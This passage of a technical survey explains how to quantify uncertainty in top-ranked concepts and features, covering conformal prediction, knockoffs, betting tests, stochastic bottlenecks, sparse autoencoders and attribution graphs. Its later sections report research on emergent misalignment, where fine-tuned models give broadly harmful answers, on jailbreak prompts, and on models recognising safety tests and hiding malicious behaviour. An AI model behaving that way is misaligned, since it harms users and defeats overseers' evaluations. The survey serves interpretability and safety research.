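where λ controls how much the concepts below place K count. The second compares the scores with the truth. If $t_{(j)}$ is 1 when the concept in place $j$ is present and 0 when it is absent,

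$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl|t_{(j)}-a_{(j)}\bigr| + \lambda\sum_{j=K+1}^{m}\bigl|t_{(j)}-a_{(j)}\bigr| .$$

In general, the two formulas agree only if the K highest-scoring concepts are exactly the ones present. For the bird photo with K = 3 and λ = 0, the first formula gives 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30 whatever the photo shows. If the throat isn't black, the second gives 1.00. Qian and colleagues also use one symbol for both the set of true concepts and the top-K set, which makes the assumption that the two sets match easy to miss.

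Only the second formula can produce a useful conformal set. The first doesn't depend on the true answer, so it would give every candidate answer for a photo the same score, and the set would contain all of them or none.

Suppose we apply the second formula to the bird, with λ = 1 and an invented threshold of 2.0. With this λ, K drops out, and $s$ is the total distance between the scores and a candidate set of concepts. The closest candidate contains the six concepts that score above 0.5, at a distance of 1.62. Removing orange wing patch from that set gives 1.82, and adding forked tail to it gives 1.88. Every other candidate exceeds the threshold, which leaves three possible sets. All three include perching shape, plain head, black throat, small size and white belly, and none includes long bill. They differ only on orange wing patch and forked tail, so it remains uncertain whether the bird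 has either feature.

Qian and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments. Concepts ranked below K then have no effect on the second formula, so readers can't use the resulting set to rule any of them in or out.

They also turn the concept result into a set of possible classes. For each class, they use gradient descent, as in an adversarial attack, to search for a score vector within distance $Q$ of the image's own scores that makes the final layer predict that class. If they find one, they add the class to the set.

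Suppose the bias of the bird's closest rival were 0.5 higher, cutting the species' lead to 0.886. Lowering forked tail from 0.37 to 0 and orange wing patch from 0.60 to 0.41 would then make the rival win. These changes total 0.56, which is within the threshold of 2.0, so both species would be in the set.

Qian and colleagues claim that this set contains the true class with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Their proof shows that the non-conformity scores are exchangeable, but the claim also depends on a link from concepts to classes. Even when the true concepts lie within distance $Q$, the set might omit the true class if the final layer misclassifies those concepts. This gap matters little in their experiments, where the true concept determines the class, but it could matter for bird classification.

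### Results and the limits of the guarantee

The experiments used two image collections, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. In CIFAR-100, the 100 classes served as concepts and 20 broader groups as the classes to predict, such as "people" for "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". In MNIST, the ten handwritten digits were the concepts and five ranges, such as 4 to 5, were the classes. The naive rule used for comparison adds concepts in descending order of probability until their probabilities total at least $1-\varepsilon$. The table shows how often the set missed the true concept, averaged over ten runs.

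| Permitted error | CIFAR-100, conformal | CIFAR-100, naive | MNIST, conformal | MNIST, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.121 | 0.139 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.005 |

The conformal sets stayed within the permitted error every time. The naive rule exceeded it on CIFAR-100 at 0.05 and erred far less than permitted on MNIST. But an error rate close to the permitted one isn't always an advantage. A good digit classifier nearly always gives the true digit the highest score, so sets that miss it in 17% of images are probably often empty.

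Qian and colleagues counted how often the class set contained only the true class. With a permitted error of 0.10, this happened for 84.7% of CIFAR-100 images, against 78.6% for the naive rule and 80.5% for ordinary conformal prediction on the classes alone. The 84.7% can be below the guaranteed 90% because the guarantee also counts sets that contain the true class along with others.

Each image in these tests has exactly one true concept, so they provide little evidence about photos with many true concepts and close scores. Sets are likely to grow quickly for such photos. If a model with 112 concepts gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, it gets all of them right in only 3.3% of photos. A collection would then need a great many candidate sets to contain the complete true set 90% of the time.

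The guarantee covers concepts that are present according to the calibration labels. It holds only on average, over images drawn like the calibration data. If one photo in ten shows a rare species, sets that are right for 94% of photos of common species and 54% of photos of rare ones still satisfy a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover which concepts drove the prediction. The bird's five undisputed concepts include small size and white belly, which add nothing to the predicted species' lead over its closest rival.

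### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Other methods test directly whether a concept matters. Each starts from a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement that the concept doesn't matter, and reports the concept only if the data contradict that statement strongly enough. When someone tests many concepts, a few will pass by luck. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported concepts that don't matter.

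Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, limit this rate by giving every concept a decoy. A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a concept's scores, generated without using the class labels. The copies must be related to one another and to the originals in such a way that swapping any concept with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The researchers fit one linear model to the originals and copies together and compute

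$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j| ,$$

where $b_j$ is the coefficient of the original and $\tilde b_j$ that of the copy. If a concept doesn't matter, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. With a limit of $q$, the method reports the concepts with $W_j \ge \tau$, where τ is the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

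$$\frac{1+|\{j : W_j \le -t\}|}{|\{j : W_j \ge t\}|} \le q .$$

With $q = 0.1$, at least ten concepts must pass, because the top of the fraction is never below 1.

The null hypothesis is that the concept's coefficient is zero in the linear model that best predicts the class label across the population. It is therefore about how concepts relate to true labels, not about a model's decision on one photo.

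To check the error rate, Xu and colleagues invented class labels for a large set of celebrity faces, so they knew which concepts mattered. Their method kept the false discovery rate below the limit of 0.1, while the rate exceeded that limit in most cases when they selected every concept with a non-zero weight under a sparsity penalty.

With real labels, the knockoff method selected more than 80% of the concepts, because nearly every learned concept had some relation to the class. For coloured digits, it selected colour and brightness, which don't determine the digit. Adding a sparsity penalty while training the concept detectors removed both, but this changes the model being explained. With enough data, a test of whether an effect is exactly zero will detect tiny effects as well as large ones, so a concept can pass the test without being one of the main reasons.

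### Testing predictions by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test the predictions of a fixed model instead of the true labels. The model can be non-linear, and the user chooses the concepts, typically about 20. There are three null hypotheses for a concept $j$ with score $a_j$ and a model output $\hat y$:

- *Global:* across photos, $\hat y$ is independent of $a_j$.
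- *Global conditional:* $\hat y$ is independent of $a_j$ once all the other concept scores are known.
- *Local:* for one photo and a chosen group of its concept scores, fixing $a_j$ as well doesn't change the distribution of $\hat y$.

The test works like a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of $M_0 = 1$ and repeatedly bets against the null hypothesis:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t) .$$

Here $v_t$ is the share of wealth at stake and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero, and the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most α. For α = 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20.

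For the global test, Teneggi and Sulam take two photos, swap their scores for the concept, and bet on the difference between the real and swapped pairs. If the output doesn't depend on the concept, the swapped pairs look like the real ones and the bets earn nothing on average. For the conditional test, they replace the score with one drawn from its distribution given the other concepts. The local test uses internal activation vectors that match the photo on the chosen concepts, and compares the model's outputs with and without also matching concept $j$.

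A stronger dependence usually makes the wealth grow faster, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon the test rejects the null hypothesis for each one. If the wealth grew by a steady 10% per round, it would pass the threshold of 20 after 32 rounds, and at 2% it would take 152. The limit on false alarms doesn't cover this ranking, because guarantees about rejection times are still an open problem. When testing several concepts, they raise the threshold to limit the false discovery rate. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133.

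One experiment used a network trained to count coloured digits in artificial images. The number of red threes was related to the number of green fives only in images that also had orange threes. In the local test, green fives were important for the predicted number of red threes only in those images. A saliency map highlighted only the red threes, so it could not show this dependence.

The results also depended on the sample size and the method of comparing distributions. With only 100 samples, the conditional test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. When the researchers compared distributions with a linear function, the same test almost never rejected the null hypothesis. A concept that fails the test may therefore still matter.

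Teneggi and Sulam used photos of animals to test 20 attributes per species, half typical of the species and half absent from it. They compared eight vision-language models, including several versions of CLIP. The table shows the average agreement between the models' rankings, where 1 is perfect, and how well the ten top-ranked attributes matched the typical ones.

| Method | Rank agreement | F1 score for typical attributes |
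|---|---|---|
| Global test | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Global conditional test | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Weights of a post-hoc bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The F1 score again treats a concept's presence as a stand-in for its importance. In a test on single bird photos that used human annotations instead of the models' concept scores, F1 reached 0.93. The local test can therefore work well with accurate concept information, but this result doesn't measure how well it works with noisy scores.

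The conditional test can leave out both of two near-synonymous concepts. If "pale underside" always has the same score as "white belly", each adds nothing once the other is known, so the null hypothesis is true for both and neither should appear in the list. The local test can list a concept even if the final layer gives it no weight. If black throats and orange wing patches tend to occur together, fixing the throat score changes the likely wing score and therefore the output, so the test can report black throat as important unless it already fixes the wing patch.

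### Confidence in the ranks

A concept can pass an importance test without belonging in the top three. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranks directly. For the feature in place $i$, the null hypothesis is that some lower-ranked feature has a true score at least as high. The highest estimate is often highest partly by luck, so the test accounts for the feature having come out ahead.

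To check the order, the procedure tests first place, then second, and so on, stopping at the first rank it can't confirm. To check only which K features belong in the list, it compares each listed feature with each omitted one. Either way, the chance of confirming something false is at most α if the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances.

The experiments used input features from five datasets, not concepts. For 30 inputs per dataset, Goldwasser and Hooker computed Shapley shares 50 times with new random samples and treated the most common ranking as correct. The error rate never exceeded α in any of the 60 combinations of dataset, method and setting. But on German credit data with α = 0.05, the test couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

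Sampling until the test succeeds would raise the error rate, because the test may succeed by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use a sequential test, or discard the samples for two features after a failed comparison and draw new ones. With a permitted error of 10% and a limited number of samples, the sequential version confirmed top-five sets on all five datasets but did not confirm the order of the features within those sets on any dataset.

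For two neighbouring concepts with equal errors, the p-value for first place is usually twice the chance that they swap. With an error of $s = 0.05$, the bird's orange wing patch and small size have an 8% chance of swapping, so the p-value is 0.16 and the test can't confirm first place at α = 0.1. It can confirm the top four as a set, because a swap across the wide gap below the fourth is very unlikely.

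These numbers depend on what $s$ measures. Goldwasser and Hooker's test accounts for sampling error, but the contributions in a linear final layer have none, so the test would confirm the bird's whole ranking, including white belly's lead of 0.01. Including variation between training runs would require training several models, and the result would describe their average rather than the model in use.

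### Models that output a distribution

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the concept scores. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of model that do this. A *probabilistic* concept bottleneck model estimates a separate spread for each dimension of a hidden variable, while a *stochastic* one also estimates how the dimensions vary together.

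Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the stochastic form. For an image $x$, the concept logits $z$ follow a normal distribution,

$$z \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)\bigr),$$

where $\mu(x)$ contains the average logits and $\Sigma(x)$ their variances and covariances. If a user corrects the breast colour of a bird, for example, the model can update the colour of the underparts as well.

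Drawing many samples gives each concept a probability of belonging to the top K. With $N$ draws,

$$\pi_j \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,n : \text{concept } j \text{ is in the top } K \text{ of draw } n\,\}\bigr| .$$

These probabilities add up to K. Suppose the bird's contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. For K = 3, orange wing patch has a probability of over 99%, small size 90%, white belly 60% and forked tail 50%. The other four are close to zero. A display with these numbers would show that white belly is only slightly more likely than forked tail to make the top three.

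Covariances can change the result considerably. In the presence ranking, black throat has a logit of 1.73 and small size 1.39. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 and they vary independently, black throat ranks higher in 69% of draws. With a correlation of 0.9, it ranks higher in 94%, because the two logits mostly rise and fall together.

The results also depend on the step at which the concepts are ranked. In the models that Marcou and colleagues describe, each sampled logit sets the probability of drawing a 1 rather than a 0, and the final layer receives only the drawn value. Forked tail would then contribute 2.0 in about 37% of draws and nothing in the rest. Its average contribution would still be 0.74, but its chance of making the top three would differ from the 50% above.

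The weights can have distributions too. If a weight $w$ and a score $a$ have independent errors with standard deviations $s_w$ and $s_a$, the contribution has a variance of

$$w^2 s_a^2 + a^2 s_w^2 + s_a^2 s_w^2 .$$

The standard deviation is 0.12 for forked tail and 0.17 for black throat when $s_a = 0.05$ and $s_w = 0.2$. An uncertain weight has more effect on a concept with a high score, so ignoring errors in the weights can understate the uncertainty for black throat.

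### Whether the stated uncertainty tracks ambiguity

A wide distribution is useful only if it marks photos in which the concept is hard to judge. Penaloza and colleagues object that both kinds of model learn the distribution of a hidden variable, not of the concepts. They propose a training method and show that it is equivalent to learning the concept distribution directly. They also raise a concern about labels that applies more widely. Training often crops images at random, so an image can keep the label "forked tail" after the crop has removed the tail. The model then learns to predict the concept with high confidence from images that don't show it.

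Marcou and colleagues measured accuracy, AUC and the effect of correcting concepts, all of which can improve even if the spread is wrong. Their model also adds unnamed hidden variables to supply information that the concepts lack, and the probabilities for the named concepts do not show how much these variables influenced the prediction.

The Gaussian-process model of Debole and colleagues (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its probabilities match observed frequencies on average, but this doesn't show that its uncertainty is highest for the photos people find ambiguous. The bird dataset could be used to test this, because annotators marked each label as "not visible", "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". If the model's uncertainty tracks ambiguity, it should be higher for labels marked with the first two.

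### The bird under each method

The table uses this section's invented numbers. For the betting test, the output is the species' lead over its closest rival, and the test has enough data to detect any real effect.

| Method | What it would print for the bird |
|---|---|
| Conformal set, 90% | five concepts present, long bill absent, orange wing patch and forked tail undecided |
| Knockoffs, limit of 0.1 | nothing, because eight concepts are too few |
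| Betting, global conditional | orange wing patch and forked tail |
| Rank test, $s = 0.05$, α = 0.1 | the top four contributions, without a confirmed order |
| Distribution, K = 3 | orange wing patch over 99%, small size 90%, white belly 60%, forked tail 50% |

Only the betting test identifies just the two concepts that separate the species, and it does so only because it tests the lead. If it tested the species' total instead, all eight concepts would eventually pass, because all have non-zero weights. The rank test and the distribution would also give different results if they were applied to contributions to the lead.

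Conformal sets take little compute once someone has labelled the calibration images. Qian and colleagues computed the concept sets in about 1 millisecond per MNIST image and 10 milliseconds per CIFAR-100 image on a modern graphics processor. Knockoffs require a labelled dataset and, for most concept scores, a separate network to generate the copies, but one analysis then covers all photos.

Testing by betting needs no concept labels if a text encoder supplies the scores, but its computing time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of rounds. The experiments on animal images allowed up to 400 samples for the global test and 800 for the conditional one. A local explanation requires new tests for every photo. The rank test is easy to compute but needs repeated estimates, and detecting a gap of 0.01 can take thousands of samples.

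A stochastic bottleneck requires a new model and concept labels for training. With 112 concepts, it must also estimate 6,328 variances and covariances for each photo. After that, drawing a thousand samples and counting how often each concept ranks in the top three takes little time.

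## Lists of top features in language models

An analysis of a language model can involve millions of features, whereas the image classifiers in the earlier sections score at most a few thousand concepts. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token position as a vector of activations. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to break these vectors into features, then sort the features and read the top of the list. They may sort by strength of activation, by attribution to a particular output, or by how much each feature's activation changed between two versions of a model. They usually name a feature only after it has ranked highly.

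### The cut inside the autoencoder

Some sparse autoencoders contain a top-K operation of their own. In the TopK autoencoder of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an activation vector $x$ becomes a sparse vector $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

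The encoder scores every feature, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the vectors of the features that remain. Training minimises the squared distance between the input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$.

This $k$ limits how many features can describe one token. A list made for a reader leaves out more features. With $k = 64$, a text of 100 tokens can have up to 6,400 non-zero activations, and a display might show ten of them.

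The language model normally continues its computation with $x$, not $\hat x$, so setting the other features to zero doesn't remove anything from the model. The difference $x - \hat x$, called the *reconstruction error*, belongs to no feature, so it can't appear in any ranking of features, however long.

A small reconstruction error can matter a lot. Suppose $x$ is the sum of three perpendicular vectors with lengths 3, 2 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps the first two. The squared error is 1, out of a total squared length of 14, or about 7%. But if the next layer responds only to the third vector, the autoencoder has lost everything that affects the output.

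*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. Suppose the scores are 9, 7, 5 and 1 for one token and 4, 2, 1 and 0 for another. With $k = 2$, ordinary TopK keeps two scores for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four highest overall, which are 9, 7, 5 and 4, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method.

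A feature can also have a positive score for a token but be set to zero because competing features have higher scores. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *rank interference*. A zero in a TopK autoencoder is therefore weaker evidence of absence than a zero in an autoencoder that treats each feature separately.

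### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by their influence on the next token. The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of some of the model's layers instead of reconstructing its activations. It uses a threshold for each feature rather than TopK. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

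When the transcoder replaced those layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. Even so, an 11.5% error in the activations doesn't mean that features account for 88.5% of the behaviour.

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as *error nodes*, so the output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. In the resulting graph, features, prompt tokens and error nodes feed into later features and finally into the output. The strength of each connection from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight, like a contribution in a concept bottleneck model.

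Many features affect the output only through other features, so the ranking has to include indirect paths. The method takes the absolute value of every connection and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

In an invented example, the output receives +3 from feature P and −1 from feature Q, so their influences are 0.75 and 0.25. Half of P's input comes from feature R and half from an error node. R and the error node therefore each have an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, though neither connects directly to the output. If R and Q depend only on words in the prompt, 62.5% of the influence traces back to the prompt and the other 37.5% starts in the error node. The ranking also hides that Q made the output less likely.

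The graph uses a coverage rule, keeping the highest-ranking nodes up to a chosen share of the total influence. The default is 80%, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. The table shows the effect of other thresholds for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. *Completeness* is the share of input to influential nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens, with removed nodes counted as errors.

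| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, 30% of this input is unexplained, and 55 nodes are still too many to read as a list. Researchers simplify the graph further by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of an open-source tool, gives the same 80% as its default and a limit of 7,500 features per graph.

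How many components are enough also depends on how much of the output one wants to reproduce. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the part of a model, at a given size, that best approximates the full model's output. They find that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A small set of components can therefore account for the top prediction without accounting for the less likely ones.

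### Testing the graph

Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking by switching off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the strength of the direct connection and then activation, even though sorting by activation is the simplest way to make a feature list.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and its graph contains separate paths for the size of the sum and for its last digit. The researchers also tested this explanation by reversing the features that represent a final digit of 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

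Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, a direct connection in the graph is a linear effect, so changing one feature is almost certain to change the feature it connects to as predicted. Checking whether the later, indirect effects also follow is more informative. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the output. In the graph for an acronym ending in "DAG", reversing the feature for "say a word with A in second place" had little effect, but multiplying it by −5 clearly changed the output. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

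How far down the list the decisive feature stood has no single answer here, because researchers merge features into groups before testing them. Sometimes the decisive feature isn't on the list at all:

- *Attention.* For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Further investigation found three features that mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial.
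- *Inactive features.* Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that recognition of a familiar name suppresses. Their silence helps explain why the model answers, but the graph includes only active features. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".
- *Error nodes.* When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

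### Features ranked by change

Another way to rank features is to compare two versions of a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model malicious in general. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about topics such as health or car maintenance. The resulting models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

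The researchers used a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million features and $k = 64$. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, then ranked the features by the increase, averaged over nine misaligned models. They tested the top 1,000 features by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a feature's vector to the model's activations at every token.

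The first round used the same steering strength for every feature. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, the researchers tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Steering the original GPT-4o towards these features made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced the misalignment.

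The table gives each feature's original rank and its rank when the researchers used training examples instead of the test prompts. The first four features had the strongest effects.

| Feature | Rank on test prompts | Rank on training data |
|---|---|---|
| toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| understatement | 249 | 322 |
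| scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "what not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| first-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

A list of the five features that increased most would have contained none of the features in the final selection. A list of ten would have contained only the toxic persona, which ranked tenth. A large increase can therefore help identify influential features, but it doesn't measure their influence well.

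### Rank first, then intervene

The ranking made the steering experiments practical. Steering each of the 2.1 million features on 44 prompts would require about 92 million answers, even with one answer per prompt, while testing 1,000 features requires 44,000. The listed features serve as hypotheses to test, so nobody has to assume that the first one causes the behaviour.

Steering can expose an unimportant feature that ranks highly, but it can't recover an important one that falls below the cut, because nobody tests it. If the researchers had used the training-data ranking with the same limit of 1,000, they would have missed two of their ten features. Ranking by increase in activation also leaves out features that became less active, although losing a feature that restrains bad behaviour could matter as much as gaining one that promotes it. Testing features one at a time can miss those that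 work only in combination.

Steering shows that a feature can produce the behaviour, but not by itself that the extra training worked through that feature, because steering can activate it more strongly than ever happens naturally. Steering that suppresses the behaviour in misaligned models is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues also found that steering towards the toxic persona made the original model better at predicting the bad advice and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice, which suggests why training would strengthen the feature.

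None of the ten features, when steered on its own, reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour seen in any misaligned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did increase factual errors. The effects of steering with each feature can't simply be added together, so they don't show what share of the misalignment the ten features jointly explain.

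Later papers also distinguish finding a feature from testing it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) first selects candidate features, then steers them up in aligned models and down in misaligned ones, with the same 10% limit on incoherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticises another account of emergent misalignment as merely correlational because that account reports how activations align with certain directions without steering or removing them.

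### Lists of words

A list can also consist of words from the model's own vocabulary, which avoids the need to label features. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe such a method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

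$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Researchers read the top few tokens as a description of what the activation tends to make the model say. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after an instruction to "introspect deeply", words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" ranked highly in the middle layers, although the model output only the count.

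The score is an average over many contexts, so a high-ranking word may not have influenced the answer to this prompt. As with features, checking whether it did requires an intervention. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

The list also covers only part of the computation. It misses concepts that need more than one token, and roughly the first third of the layers give mostly unreadable results. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens detects, the model could still speak fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic's summary, these representations affect such reasoning despite being smaller in magnitude than others. Sorting all of a model's internal representations by size could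 therefore put the ones that matter for reasoning near the bottom.

### Split features

A single concept can be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations better while making a short list of top features less complete.

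Near-duplicate features split a concept's influence between them, as near-synonyms do in a concept bottleneck. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of its cases because more specific features cover them, a problem called *feature absorption*. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because each has its own feature. A list of top features for a text about New York could then omit the US cities feature.

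Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand. In their acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the answer. For another prompt, the differences between the three might matter, so one fixed grouping wouldn't suit every explanation. The researchers tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

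The features that Wang and colleagues found also overlap. Several of the ten concern sarcasm, and their vectors are more similar to each other than those of random features are, though not identical. Counting them as separate causes would exaggerate the variety of explanations, but merging them would hide differences such as that between sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction.

### Features that are always active

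Some features respond to almost everything in a set of inputs, which can put them at the top of an activation ranking. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on all 200 tokens of a text, and another has an activation of 50 on one token and 0 on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.25, so the first feature ranks higher. Ranking by highest activation would reverse the order.

Comparing two models removes features whose activation stays the same. A feature that averages 10 both before and after training has a change of zero, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a change of 0.5. This helps identify what training changed, but the model may still need the constant feature to behave as it does before or after training.

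Ameisen and colleagues leave some necessary but uninformative features out of their simplified diagrams, such as a feature for "this is a math problem" in the addition prompts. They suggest excluding features active on every prompt in a family. The resulting explanation is contrastive, because it covers why the model answered 95 rather than another number but not why it did arithmetic at all.

Many of the features in the misalignment study were active over long passages. Wang and colleagues note that the words with the highest activation often had no obvious connection to the concept. For such features, a heatmap of the strongest tokens can lead readers to the wrong explanation, even if the feature is important.

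### Labels written from the strongest examples

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 for this, combined with their own inspection. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started with automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

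The strongest examples show only one end of a feature's range. A feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responded more strongly to the word "synergy", so a label based on its top examples would miss its role in the prompt about basketball. Even a label that fits the strongest examples well can be wrong for a feature that appears on a list because of a weak activation with another meaning.

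People make mistakes with this method too. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic features by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from text examples alone, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first would cover 32 + 63. They expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can test every case.

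Zhang, Lin and colleagues show why even a careful label may not establish what a feature means. They treat concepts and features as sets of inputs. One feature might respond to every picture of a tiger or a car, while several other features also respond to tigers. A search for a tiger detector could return this feature, but the label "tiger" would describe only part of what activates it.

More varied evidence makes a label more trustworthy. For the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues examined web texts, chat conversations, a steered model's answers and the words the feature's vector promotes. They also checked a prediction on 15,000 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The feature separated jailbreaks instructing the model to adopt a transgressive character from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second result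 is more useful because it shows that the feature responds to the character, not just to attempts to break the rules. However, another language model had decided which jailbreaks involved a character, so the test still depended on automatic labels.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a way to test features on a list rather than relying on their strongest examples. The method selects features by cumulative influence, then measures how they respond to new prompts that vary the context around particular concepts. For the mislabelled addition feature, prompts such as 32 + 63 would have revealed the mistake.
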